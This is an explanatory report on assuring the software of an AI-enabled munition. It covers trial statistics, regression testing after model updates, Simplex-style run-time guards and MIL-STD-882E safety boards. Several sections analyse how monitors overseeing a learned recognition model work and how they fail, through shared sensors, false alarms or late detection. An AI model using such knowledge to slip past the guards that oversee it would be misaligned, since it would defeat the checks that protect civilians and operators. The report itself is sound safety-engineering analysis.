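A full simulation replaces the hardware as well. Before US testers rely on one in an operational evaluation, it goes through accreditation, which means officials decide whether to accept it for a stated use. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 lists a manual on the process. Accredited simulations can supply a large share of the trials. DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* states that the F-35 fighter's simulator supplied the final 42 per cent of the aircraft's required mission trials.

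In its fiscal 2013 report, DOT&E found that simulations of ships defending themselves against missiles could not reproduce many live-test results. Nobody has formally accredited the simulation of warhead effects for ARRW, an Air Force hypersonic missile, and DOT&E warns that this limits confidence in the simulation's predictions.

Checking a simulation's predicted failure rate takes many firings too. Suppose a simulation of the example munition predicts that 1 per cent of rounds will fail, and ten live firings all succeed. That would happen 90 per cent of the time if the prediction was right, but also 35 per cent of the time if the true rate was 10 per cent. Testers learn more by comparing predictions with measurements from each firing, such as the round's path or the moment when the model first accepts a target. A failed firing may leave them with little to compare. On the AARGM-ER, some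 test events produced limited data or none, and the software fixes that followed further slowed validation of its simulation.

#### Designed experiments

Testers can also choose the conditions of each firing so that every round provides data on several factors. Suppose they want to know how snow, darkness, woodland and target movement affect the example munition. Testing every combination takes 16 firings. A designed experiment might use eight, four in snow and four without, with the same balance for the other three factors. All eight results then contribute to the estimate for each factor.

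The saving in firings depends on the factors acting more or less separately. If the model fails only when snow and darkness coincide, these eight firings cannot distinguish that joint effect from a joint effect of woodland and movement. Pass-or-fail results are also too coarse for so few firings. If all four firings in snow failed and three of the four without snow succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

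#### Counting earlier versions

Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible failure rates and revise it as results arrive. If testers begin by treating every rate as equally likely, n clean firings give a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). They can then add m clean firings of an earlier version, each with a weight w between 0 and 1:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + wm + 1)).

Suppose the current version of the example munition has 20 clean firings and an earlier version had 60. The bound is 13.3 per cent if the old firings get no weight, 5.7 per cent at half weight, and 3.6 per cent at full weight. A programme that must show a bound of 5 per cent or lower would therefore pass at full weight but not at half weight, so the result depends on the weight chosen for the old firings.

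DOT&E supports the general approach of combining evidence. Its *2024 Annual Report* calls for using "all credible sources of information", and its report for fiscal 2025 favours combining data from "multiple independent test events". Combining results from before and after a software update assumes that the two versions fail at similar rates. The update may make that false, so an assessor should ask who decided how much weight to give the old results, on what grounds, and whether they had already seen the new ones.

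### What an update does to the record

The Army's new Javelin launcher met its reliability requirement in one user test. It missed the requirement in the next test because a new software fault repeatedly made the system abort, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The Army has since corrected the fault. Pooling the two tests would have mixed results from before and after the fault appeared.

Differences in software outside the munition can also divide the trial record. In fiscal 2022, F-35Bs released eight SDB IIs, five from aircraft running one software version and three from aircraft running another. Together the eight releases give a bound of 31 per cent. If the version affects the result, the two groups must be counted separately, and the bounds are 45 per cent for the five and 63 per cent for the three. DOT&E later reported that software compatibility between the bomb and its aircraft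 was one of the problems delaying tests.

For a recognition model, testers can at least run the old and new versions on the same scenes. Suppose the example munition has a library of 1,000. The new model gets 20 scenes right that the old one got wrong, and gets 12 wrong that the old one got right. Its error rate has fallen by 0.8 percentage points. To judge whether that could be luck, testers use McNemar's test, which considers only the 32 scenes where the two models differ:

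(20 − 12)² ÷ (20 + 12) = 2.

The p-value is about 0.16, meaning that if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. An exact calculation, which suits small numbers better, gives 0.22. Neither value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test does not show an improvement. With the same proportions of fixed and new errors, testers would need about 1,900 scenes to reach that threshold, and more if many scenes come from the same flight.

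The test compares only the totals, so it doesn't show that the munition now fails in 12 scenes where it used to succeed. Somebody has to review each of those 12 scenes, because an update can reduce the total number of errors and still make the weapon more dangerous to civilians. This would happen if the 20 fixed errors were missed tanks and the 12 new ones were buses that the model accepts as tanks.

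### What testers can reuse and what they must repeat

Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to find anything the change broke. In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which parts a change affects and focus their tests on those. Retraining can alter weights throughout a neural network, so a model retrained to recognise snow may also behave differently in scenes without it. The National Academies therefore want testers to evaluate a retrained model in both the previous and the newly observed conditions.

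| Existing evidence | After the recognition model changes |
|---|---|
| Labelled scenes | Reuse the scenes and labels, but run every scene again |
| Error rates and confidence calibration | Measure again in each operating condition |
| Robustness proofs about the model | Repeat, because they apply to the old weights |
| Proofs about the search clock, marked area and arming logic | Reuse if that code is the same and the new model cannot interfere with it |
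| Warhead and vibration tests | Reuse if the hardware is the same |
| Security tests | Repeat where the change could open a new weakness |
| Simulation accreditation | Check the simulation against new live data |

The last two rows already cause work in real programmes. After several software changes to the AARGM-ER, DOT&E may ask for a second search for cyber weaknesses before the full mock attack. In its fiscal 2020 report, DOT&E noted that the F-35 was due to receive new software every six months, but that test plans did not seem to include enough flight data to keep its simulator accredited.

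Old firings can keep some of their value after an update if engineers recorded what the seeker detected, because they can replay the recording through the new software. If the new software makes the same decisions throughout the flight, the old firing is some evidence for the new version in that scene. If it makes a different decision partway through, the munition would have steered differently from that moment, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what its seeker would have seen. That scene then needs a simulation or a new firing.

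Each update also makes the sealed test set less useful, so testers need a supply of new scenes. Tests with people also matter. In its latest report on the Javelin launcher, DOT&E recommended that soldiers try two recent software updates before the first unit received them.

### How often should armed forces update in wartime?

Trial evidence can also go out of date when the software stays the same. If the enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting, the vehicles used in the trials no longer look like the ones in the field. The National Academies consider continual retraining necessary for this reason, but found that the Air Force was unprepared for it and had no standard process for testing and sustaining AI. Commercial update systems tend to rely on a fast, constant data connection, which units near the front often lack, so trained staff may have to retrain and retest models in the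 field.

Conventional testing is slow by comparison. A version of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile finished integrated testing in May 2023 and entered service in March 2024, according to DOT&E's *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*. An enemy can change its camouflage many times in those ten months. Delay can also kill, as it did at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the Scud attack.

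After each update, however, earlier firings may no longer count towards the reliability claim. Suppose a programme releases a new version of the example munition's software every month and fires 20 rounds of each without a failure. After a year it has 240 firings without a failure. If the updates made no difference to reliability, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 per cent, but if only firings of the version in service count, it is still 13.9 per cent. Updates can also introduce faults, as one did in the Javelin launcher and, on Skeel's account, in Patriot. On the AARGM-ER, planned hardware and software changes between production lots go beyond what the approved test plan covers, and the Navy expects to declare the missile operational before its formal operational test begins.

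The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) sets no fixed amount of testing. It makes the amount depend on urgency and risk, among other things, and recommends caution that does not become paralysis. Urgency is a better reason for accepting weak evidence about how often a munition fails to find tanks than about how often it accepts civilian vehicles as targets, because failing to find a tank wastes a round, whereas accepting a bus may kill its passengers. If new netting has cut the share of tanks that the example munition finds from 95 to 30 per cent, even a poorly tested update may well find more of them.

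An assessor could therefore accept an early estimate of how many tanks the new model finds, but insist on a full rerun of the old scenes and on new pictures of civilian vehicles from the area where units will use the weapon. A test on 299 independent civilian vehicles with no false acceptances supports a claim that the false acceptance rate is at most 1 per cent. The test needs no firings, and the computer run takes seconds once someone has collected and labelled the pictures. But at a rate of 1 per cent, a munition that examines 40 civilian vehicles in one search could accept at least one of them on a third of its flights, so even an urgent update may need a much larger test or a smaller marked area.

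## Can run-time checks make up for a component that cannot be proved correct?

Neither proofs nor tests can rule out errors by the example munition's recognition model, but engineers can limit the effects of those errors. They can add a run-time guard, a small program that monitors the munition during flight and overrides the other software when the munition is about to break a stated limit. A guard can be simple enough to prove correct, but it can enforce only the limits it can check.

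### The Simplex pattern

The standard design for a run-time guard is the Simplex architecture, developed in the late 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). An advanced controller, which may contain faults, normally runs the machine. A simpler baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module compares the machine's state with specified limits and hands control to the baseline controller when necessary.

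The decision module has to act before the system reaches the limit. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time. If a car can decelerate at *a* m/s² and is *d* metres from the wall, the highest speed from which it can stop is √(2*ad*). For a car that can decelerate at 8 m/s² and is 100 metres from the wall, that speed is 40 metres per second, so the module must start braking before the car exceeds it.

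*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to make the decision. At each step, the module computes what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the baseline controller then took over. If the machine would stay safe, the advanced controller keeps control.

The safety argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore change that controller without verifying the guard again.

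The argument depends on the guard running. A fault in a shared operating system can crash both the decision module and the baseline controller, which is one reason to put them in a separate partition, as the HACMS researchers did with flight-critical software. Engineers also need to know the states from which the fallback can recover, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a constraint on any safe switching rule. The guard will interrupt needlessly if they underestimate that set of states and act too late if they overestimate it.

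Checks during operation can sometimes replace an advance proof of the fallback. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that a design using such checks is safe. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### Two precedents from aviation

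ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the pattern into requirements for unmanned aircraft. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch changes the source of commands, and a recovery function supplies safe commands. The designer sets an outer bound, which the aircraft must never cross, and an earlier threshold at which recovery begins. For the example munition's search clock, the bound would be 20 minutes and the threshold might be 19.5 minutes.

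The guarantee applies only where the monitor can detect a problem and the recovery function can still correct it. In the last moments of a munition's dive, the monitor might detect a fault too late for any steering command to prevent the impact. The guard does not cover that part of the flight, however good the monitor is. ASTM requires designers to work out this coverage and stay within it. It also recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using a guard to make up for a poorly designed main component.

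The standard's first example is a ground-collision avoidance system, a type of guard already used on US Air Force F-16s. In a piloted aircraft, the pilot is the unassured component, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and stored terrain data to predict a crash. At the last instant, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

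In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Both organisations helped develop the system. Their counts are good evidence that it works in real emergencies, but they include only successes, so they do not give a success rate.

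The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.18 per cent if every recovery was an independent trial, or 2.9 per cent if each flight counts as one trial.

Auto GCAS can rely on its map to show where the ground is, and climbing away is usually safe. A munition's guard may lack these advantages.

### What a guard can check on the example munition

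| Check | What it relies on | Part of the specification it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim point inside the marked area? | Navigation error within a known limit | Clause 1 |
| Have 20 minutes passed since release? | A clock that no other component can reset | Clause 2 |
| Does every arming condition hold? | The sensors that report each condition | Clause 3 |
| Are the sensors working? | Recognisable signs of failure, such as a frozen picture | The assumptions behind the other checks |
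| Is the object an enemy armoured vehicle? | Another judgement about the object | Clause 4 |

A guard with its own clock would have ended the search on time despite the fault that restarted the main clock. But a guard that checks sensor health cannot catch every recognition error, because the model can misclassify a harvester as a tank even when the camera is working and the picture is clear.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the same distinction between guards that need machine learning to perceive the world and guards that do not. A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a block of airspace needs only conventional navigation, but one that checks a self-driving car's actions needs an accurate picture of the traffic, because "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the surroundings.

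In a car, a run-time check can partly make up for a component that cannot be proved correct, because the emergency brake can respond to an obstacle without classifying it as a bicycle or a box. A munition's run-time check cannot work this way because its response depends on what the object is.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard can do more. Their example is a shuttle bus that runs on its own track instead of sharing a road. A marked area drawn tightly around a known formation has a similar effect, because the position check also keeps the munition away from most civilian vehicles, unless some drive in during the search.

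### Where can a munition go when the guard takes over?

If the guard doubts only one object, the munition can reject that object and continue searching. This costs a little time and perhaps a missed tank. The choice is harder when the guard has to end the flight. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can stop somewhere safe and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but a munition will run out of fuel or battery power. The possible fallbacks each have a weakness:

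- **Circle and wait.** This gives a brief fault time to clear, or an operator time to answer if the data link works. It cannot last, so the munition needs another fallback after it.
- **Come down unarmed.** The munition can still kill someone by hitting them, and it leaves explosives on the ground.
- **Fly to a point chosen in advance.** Someone may have moved there since the crew chose it, and a munition that has lost its navigation may not find it.
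- **Self-destruct in the air.** Fragments fall on whatever is below, and the mechanism could also operate at the wrong time.
- **Return and land, if the design allows it.** This brings a possibly faulty weapon back to friendly troops.

In a December 2020 test, an F-16 released two bombs that could communicate and choose targets together under preset rules. They identified the two highest-priority targets, but someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system. As a fallback, both bombs hit a preset "failsafe target location", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021). The fallback kept the error from sending them somewhere unplanned, but on a battlefield its safety would have depended on who was at that location when the bombs hit. The programme's final flight test,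 in May 2021, met its three objectives, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021).

US policy calls for a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to break off the attack or ask its operator for input, but breaking off has its own risks. If breaking off injures someone once in 1,000 uses and false alarms trigger it on one flight in ten, those false alarms add one such accident in every 10,000 flights. An assessor should compare that added harm with the harm the run-time check prevents.

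### Distrust the learned part, or justify trust in it?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches to assuring a system with a learned component. In the dependability perspective, developers trust that component as little as possible and rely on guards that people understand almost completely. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to justify confidence in the component itself through its training data, analysis and tests.

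The case for dependability is strongest where the limit is easy to measure. A proved guard on the marked area works however well the recognition model performs, even after retraining. Understanding a component makes its test results stronger evidence. If a system has run for n hours without failure and testers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate about an even chance of another n hours without failure. If there are strong reasons to think it has no critical faults, the same record can support a forecast of about 10n more hours without failure. They doubt that the second estimate applies to learned components, because nobody understands them well enough.

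Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can answer that the most serious error in the example is mistaking a bus for a tank, which a conventional guard cannot detect. A munition could stay inside the area, stop on time and arm correctly, and still kill everyone on the bus. Better training data and harder tests reduce that risk directly. Better perception can also detect a problem earlier, when a milder response is still possible.

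Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability but conclude that many systems need both approaches. Of the eight arrangements they compare, the four they consider capable of strong assurance all include a conventionally built backup guard. They model the combination on nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a simple shutdown system acts last. The munition could have a recognition model, a second model that can veto its choices, and simple guards on area, time and arming, but those guards would not check what the object is. The dependability perspective is clearly the better choice for clauses 1 to 3, but for clause 4 assessors have to rely on evidence about the models, even though it is weaker.

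### When the model and the guard fail together

A second recognition model used as a guard is useful only if it catches the first model's errors. Let e be the share of non-targets that the first model accepts, and c the share of those errors that the guard catches. The share that gets through is:

e × (1 − c).

If the component's error rate, e, is 1 in 100 and the guard catches 90 per cent of the errors, 1 output in 1,000 is an uncaught error. If the component and the guard use the same camera and the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, the rate of uncaught errors rises to 1 in 200, five times as high.

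A common cause can easily have this effect. If frost on the camera causes 44 per cent of the first model's errors, the guard catches none of those, because it receives the same frosted picture. If it catches 90 per cent of the rest, its overall catch rate is about 50 per cent. Perfecting the guard on clear pictures would only reduce the final error rate from 5 in 1,000 to 4.4 in 1,000, so a separate sensor would help much more.

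Testers can also overestimate c by testing the guard alone. A guard that rejects 90 per cent of all harvesters may reject far fewer of the ones that the first model misclassified, because those are probably the harvesters that look most like tanks. Testers therefore have to measure the catch rate on scenes that the first model got wrong. If that model misclassifies one non-target in 100, they need about 10,000 labelled non-targets to collect 100 errors, and the set has to include frost, smoke and jamming.

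Separate sensors reduce the dependence but may not remove it, because fog can affect two cameras and two instruments can rely on the same unit. In December 2023, an F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The failure caused the pilot to lose the primary flight and navigation instruments at the same time, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

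Multiplying the two failure rates is therefore naive, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it. They doubt that two systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, and like Butler and Finelli, they see no feasible way to confirm independence. Combining several views can also create a new fault. Before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds, but the software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other labels, and never worked out her path.

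### Do guards make a weapon useless?

Commanders have reason to worry that false alarms will make munitions with several guards abort too often. If a guard checks the navigation once a second for 20 minutes and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, about 11 per cent of full-length flights will have at least one false alarm. To keep that share below 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 120,000 checks. Engineers can design the guard to act only on several bad readings in a row, but it then responds later to real faults.

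The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same problem. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the system was required to activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service is still expanding and upgrading it. This suggests that its interruptions are tolerable, although a measured false-alarm rate would be better evidence.

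If jamming makes every munition abort, the enemy has an easy defence. The guard can instead tighten its limits as the navigation error grows, allowing only aim points that are farther from the edge of the marked area than the largest likely error. In a square area two kilometres wide, an error of 50 metres leaves 90 per cent of the area available, and an error of 300 metres leaves 49 per cent. At 1,000 metres nothing is left and the munition has to break off. The enemy has then defeated that round, but if the munition kept attacking, its navigation system could no longer confirm that it was inside the area. Trials should count such aborts as mission failures, so that the results show how much the guard reduces the weapon's effectiveness.

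A second recognition model used as a guard has a different drawback, because it rejects some valid targets. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of vehicles were valid targets, 34 per cent of the first model's acceptances were wrong. If the guard passes 95 per cent of the valid targets that the first model accepts, the munition finds about 90 per cent of valid targets instead of 95. If the guard also catches 90 per cent of the first model's errors, only 5 per cent of the remaining acceptances are wrong, and many commanders might think that worth the additional missed targets. If it catches only 50 per cent of the errors, 21 per cent of the remaining acceptances are wrong, and the munition misses just as many valid targets.

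## What do munition safety boards ask of software?

Armed forces employ officials to stop weapons from killing people by accident. Before soldiers handle a new munition, these officials want to know what could go wrong, how bad it would be, and who has accepted the remaining risk. They call this discipline system safety. Its main rulebook in the United States is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), usually shortened to 882E.

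### From a hazard to a signature

A programme that follows 882E starts by listing hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. The example munition, for instance, might still be searching after 20 minutes, when friendly troops may have entered the area. Engineers trace the hazard to the software that contributes to it, in this case the search clock, and judge how severe and how likely the accident would be. They choose measures to reduce the risk, verify that the measures are in place and validate that they work. A named authority then accepts the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. The programme records each step in a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can access.

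The standard ranks measures by how well they work. Removing the hazard through a different design comes first, followed by changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. If an accident could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. This matters for munitions that lock on after launch, which US policy counts as semi-autonomous only if crews follow sound procedures. A safety board could accept that classification and still want an engineered feature, such as a guard on the marked area.

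Acceptance applies to a specified configuration of hardware and software. After an update, someone has to check whether the earlier acceptance still covers the weapon. If the update creates a hazard or raises a known risk, the authority must decide again whether to accept the risk. The definitions and general requirements of 882E bind every programme that uses it, but the more detailed tasks apply only if the contract lists them.

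### Is a strike on the wrong object a mishap?

The standard calls an accident a "mishap" and defines it as an event "resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to property or the environment. If the example munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers, their deaths are unintentional, so on a plain reading the strike is a mishap.

For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the 2023 directive comes close to settling whether system safety covers strikes on unintended targets. It requires system safety under 882E "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and it defines such engagements by what commanders and operators intended, not by what the software selected. That definition weakens the argument a sceptic could make, that a munition did what its makers built it to do if it found, hit and destroyed what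 its software selected. The 882E process also tells programmes to consider harm to the public, although the 2012 foreword describes the aim as protecting "personnel" from accidental death, which sounds like the department's own staff.

In September 2023, the department issued Change 1 to the standard, which added a requirement for programmes to identify any civilian harm requirements that apply to their weapon and write them into its specification (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind the change gave examples of useful features, including a pre-planned way to abort after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, present the directive on autonomous weapons as one of the policies that support the same goal. A departmental instruction of December 2023 directs senior officials to build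 civilian protection into system safety policy, according to the Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation*.

The new definition of civilian harm doesn't depend on intent, so it includes collateral damage that a commander foresaw. But it covers only civilians and civilian objects, which excludes the surrendered tank crew, the medics in an army ambulance and the commander's own troops. Their protection under 882E still depends on whether harm to them counts as a "mishap". Failing to find a tank is neither a mishap nor civilian harm, so a safety board has a direct interest in the recognition model's false-positive rate but not in its false-negative rate.

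### Control, severity and the criticality index

For most hazards, 882E combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, it calls finding the probability of failure "difficult at best" and substitutes the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. Control and severity together give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
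|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism or an operator has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, and several independent mechanisms cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: the software only informs decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
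| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill one person, so a mishap that could kill a farmer on a harvester falls in the same column as one that could kill 40 people on a bus. "Autonomous" here describes a single software function, which differs from its meaning in the directive. A weapon whose operator picks every target can therefore still contain functions in the top row.

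Each index sets a minimum amount of work, which the standard calls the level of rigour:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 2:** the same, without the analysis of code.
- **Index 3:** analyse the requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 4:** carry out safety testing only.
- **Index 5:** no safety work, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function has no bearing on safety.

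The example munition's arming logic, which sends the command to arm, could contribute to a death. If separate physical safety features must also release before the warhead can go off, and the board agrees that independent mechanisms cover every hazardous condition, the arming logic belongs in row 3 and gets index 2. If the software could arm the warhead by itself, it belongs in row 1 and gets index 1.

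The recognition model belongs in row 1, with an index of 1, because nobody can correct it once the data link fails, and the guards on area and time do not distinguish a bus from a tank. If the link works and the operator can veto an attack, the model moves to row 2 at best, where the index is still 1. It gets the less critical index of 2 only if she has to approve each attack and independent mechanisms cover each way the model could be wrong. Her approval may not count as such a mechanism if she sees only the picture the model used, with the model's label on it.

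Index 1 also requires an analysis of the code. This is the task most likely to find a fault in the arming logic, but it may be the least useful one for the recognition model.

882E refers programmes to a joint US handbook and to AOP-52, NATO's guidance on designing and assessing software for munitions, for advice on how to do these analyses. Allied programmes can use AOP-52 too, but for US programmes 882E prevails where the two conflict. The US services have also issued a guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

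### When the work is missing

Under 882E, a programme can skip required tasks without automatically failing, but it must record the missing work as a risk. If any task for an index 1 function is incomplete, the programme must document the software's contribution to risk as High. The level is Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment and ask the proper authority to accept the risk.

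Under this rule, if nobody has analysed the arming logic, for example, the programme cannot call its risk low just because no trial has gone wrong. An official under pressure can still accept a High risk and move on, but the decision is recorded under that official's name. Finishing the tasks doesn't automatically earn a low rating either, because engineers then use the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard, according to slides published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association.

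That reassessment brings probability back. For a catastrophic mishap, the standard's risk matrix gives these levels:

| Probability of the mishap | Risk level |
|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High |
| Remote | Serious |
| Improbable, generally less than one in a million | Medium |

882E defines each probability level twice, once for the life of a single item and once for the whole inventory, and for single-use weapons the two definitions can give different levels. Suppose the example munition has a 4 per cent chance per flight of accepting a civilian vehicle as a target, as in the earlier calculation. Each round flies only once, so for a single item the mishap is "unlikely, but possible", which makes it remote. In an inventory of 1,000 rounds it would happen about 40 times, which fits "will occur several times" and makes it occasional. The munition is therefore a Serious risk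 under the single-item definition and a High risk under the inventory definition. Programmes have to document the numbers behind their probability levels, and an assessor should look at those numbers before the risk level.

Testing cannot feasibly show that the recognition model's risk is as low as Medium. That would require a mishap chance of one in a million per flight, which, with 40 civilian vehicles in view on each flight, means one false acceptance in 40 million vehicles. Demonstrating that rate would take about 120 million independent test vehicles without an error. The standard lets a programme without data choose a probability level from the verbal descriptions, so a team could declare the mishap improbable, but a board should refuse this for a trained model. The risk is then at least Serious, and any Serious or High risk needs formal agreement from a representative of the weapon's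 users who is equal in rank to the authority accepting the risk.

### Why fuzes can meet one in a million

Fuze boards hold designers to a limit that looks just as severe, a one-in-a-million chance of unintended arming. MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety, and STANAG 4187, its NATO counterpart, both set this limit, and no programme fires the 3 million rounds needed to demonstrate it by testing.

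Designers can break the claim into smaller ones. Suppose two simple safety features each keep the warhead safe on their own, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million times. Showing that each feature meets its rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so two features need about 6,000. Engineers can run those tests on a bench, without a warhead or a flight. Confidence in the combined claim is slightly lower, at least 90 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.

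This argument depends mostly on the features failing independently. If 1 in 100 failures of one feature has a cause that also defeats the other, such as corrosion, the chance of a double failure rises to about 11 in a million. But because the features are few, simple and well understood, engineers can list the possible shared causes, inspect for each one and change the design to remove it.

A recognition model has no parts whose failure rates an engineer can measure separately and multiply together, and a second model would share many of its errors. The model's error rate also depends on what is in the marked area, while the conditions around a safety feature in a storage bunker stay much the same every day.

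The two limits also apply to different events. A munition that dives on a bus has still armed when it was supposed to, so a fuze board's certificate is good evidence about clause 3 of the example munition's specification but no evidence about clause 4.

### Analysing code when the behaviour is in the weights

A reviewer could check every line of the code that runs the recognition model without examining the weights that determine its answers. It is unclear whether that would complete the code analysis for index 1.

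The definitions in 882E suggest that examining only the code is not enough. They define software as computer instructions together with the computer data that a machine needs to operate, and a model's weights are data. On that reading, a programme that has examined only the code has left a task incomplete and must record a High risk. A programme manager would probably prefer to count only the code as software, and the standard's general requirements contain no reference to trained models and no method for analysing them.

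Kroll and Berzins point out that the lack of an explicit specification for a trained model also complicates safety analysis under 882E. They consider it possible to set bounds and claim that any learned behaviour inside them is safe, but they warn that the assumptions behind such claims are hard to validate. The guards on area and time are such bounds.

The Army's Armaments Center has been working on new tasks. Schumeg and Werner (2023), in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe plans to adapt the level-of-rigour tasks and the criticality index to AI. They also propose a development process in which the training data must be complete and certified before training starts, and in which the trained model needs its own safety assessment and approval. Their slides set out goals and not finished tasks. A board that had to decide today could interpret the existing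 tasks along these lines:

| Required task | Question about the arming logic | Question about the recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Is every necessary condition on the list? | Are there error limits for each operating condition, and for ambulances and buses? |
| Architecture | Can another component send the arming command? | Can a faulty model affect the clock, the marked area or arming? |
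| Design | What happens if a sensor fails? | Which pictures trained the model, and who labelled them? |
| Code | Does the code follow the list? | Can a verifier or a search find dangerous errors in the trained network? |
| Safety testing | Does the logic stay safe when testers inject faults? | How often does the model accept civilian vehicles it has never seen? |

The answers in the middle column can be close to final. The answers in the right-hand column are matters of degree, and the standard sets no figure for how much is enough, so the board has to decide.

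#### Is a successor on the way?

A new edition of 882E is not imminent. The department set up a working group in 2021 to revise or replace the standard. Government policy favours outside standards where practical, so the group first looked at 31 of them. Hales reports that only one seemed viable and that the group rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before people were exposed to it.

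DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a technical team had identified 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The Pentagon's chief AI office was among the specialist bodies involved. If senior officials chose to keep the standard, the plan was to publish an 882F and then an 882G. As of early December 2026, no 882F was publicly known. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the 2023 text as current, and a local Air Force safety supplement from May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still cites it.

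Other guidance partly fills the gap, but practitioners still see a shortage. An updated Pentagon guide to the safety of unmanned systems includes an assessment of AI, according to OUSD(R&E)'s *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar on Army aviation software, says that policies lack detailed guidance and that the Army is losing institutional knowledge while it modernises.

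### Who decides?

No single board judges the whole munition. The US Navy has its own board to review the safety of weapons with explosives. A joint-service working group on weapon safety operates under a departmental instruction, according to OUSD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Safety staff also review the documents that state what a new weapon is for, so a board can object to a requirement before anyone has trained a model to meet it. DeLuca and Vega note that the guide for those reviews treats 882E as a baseline.

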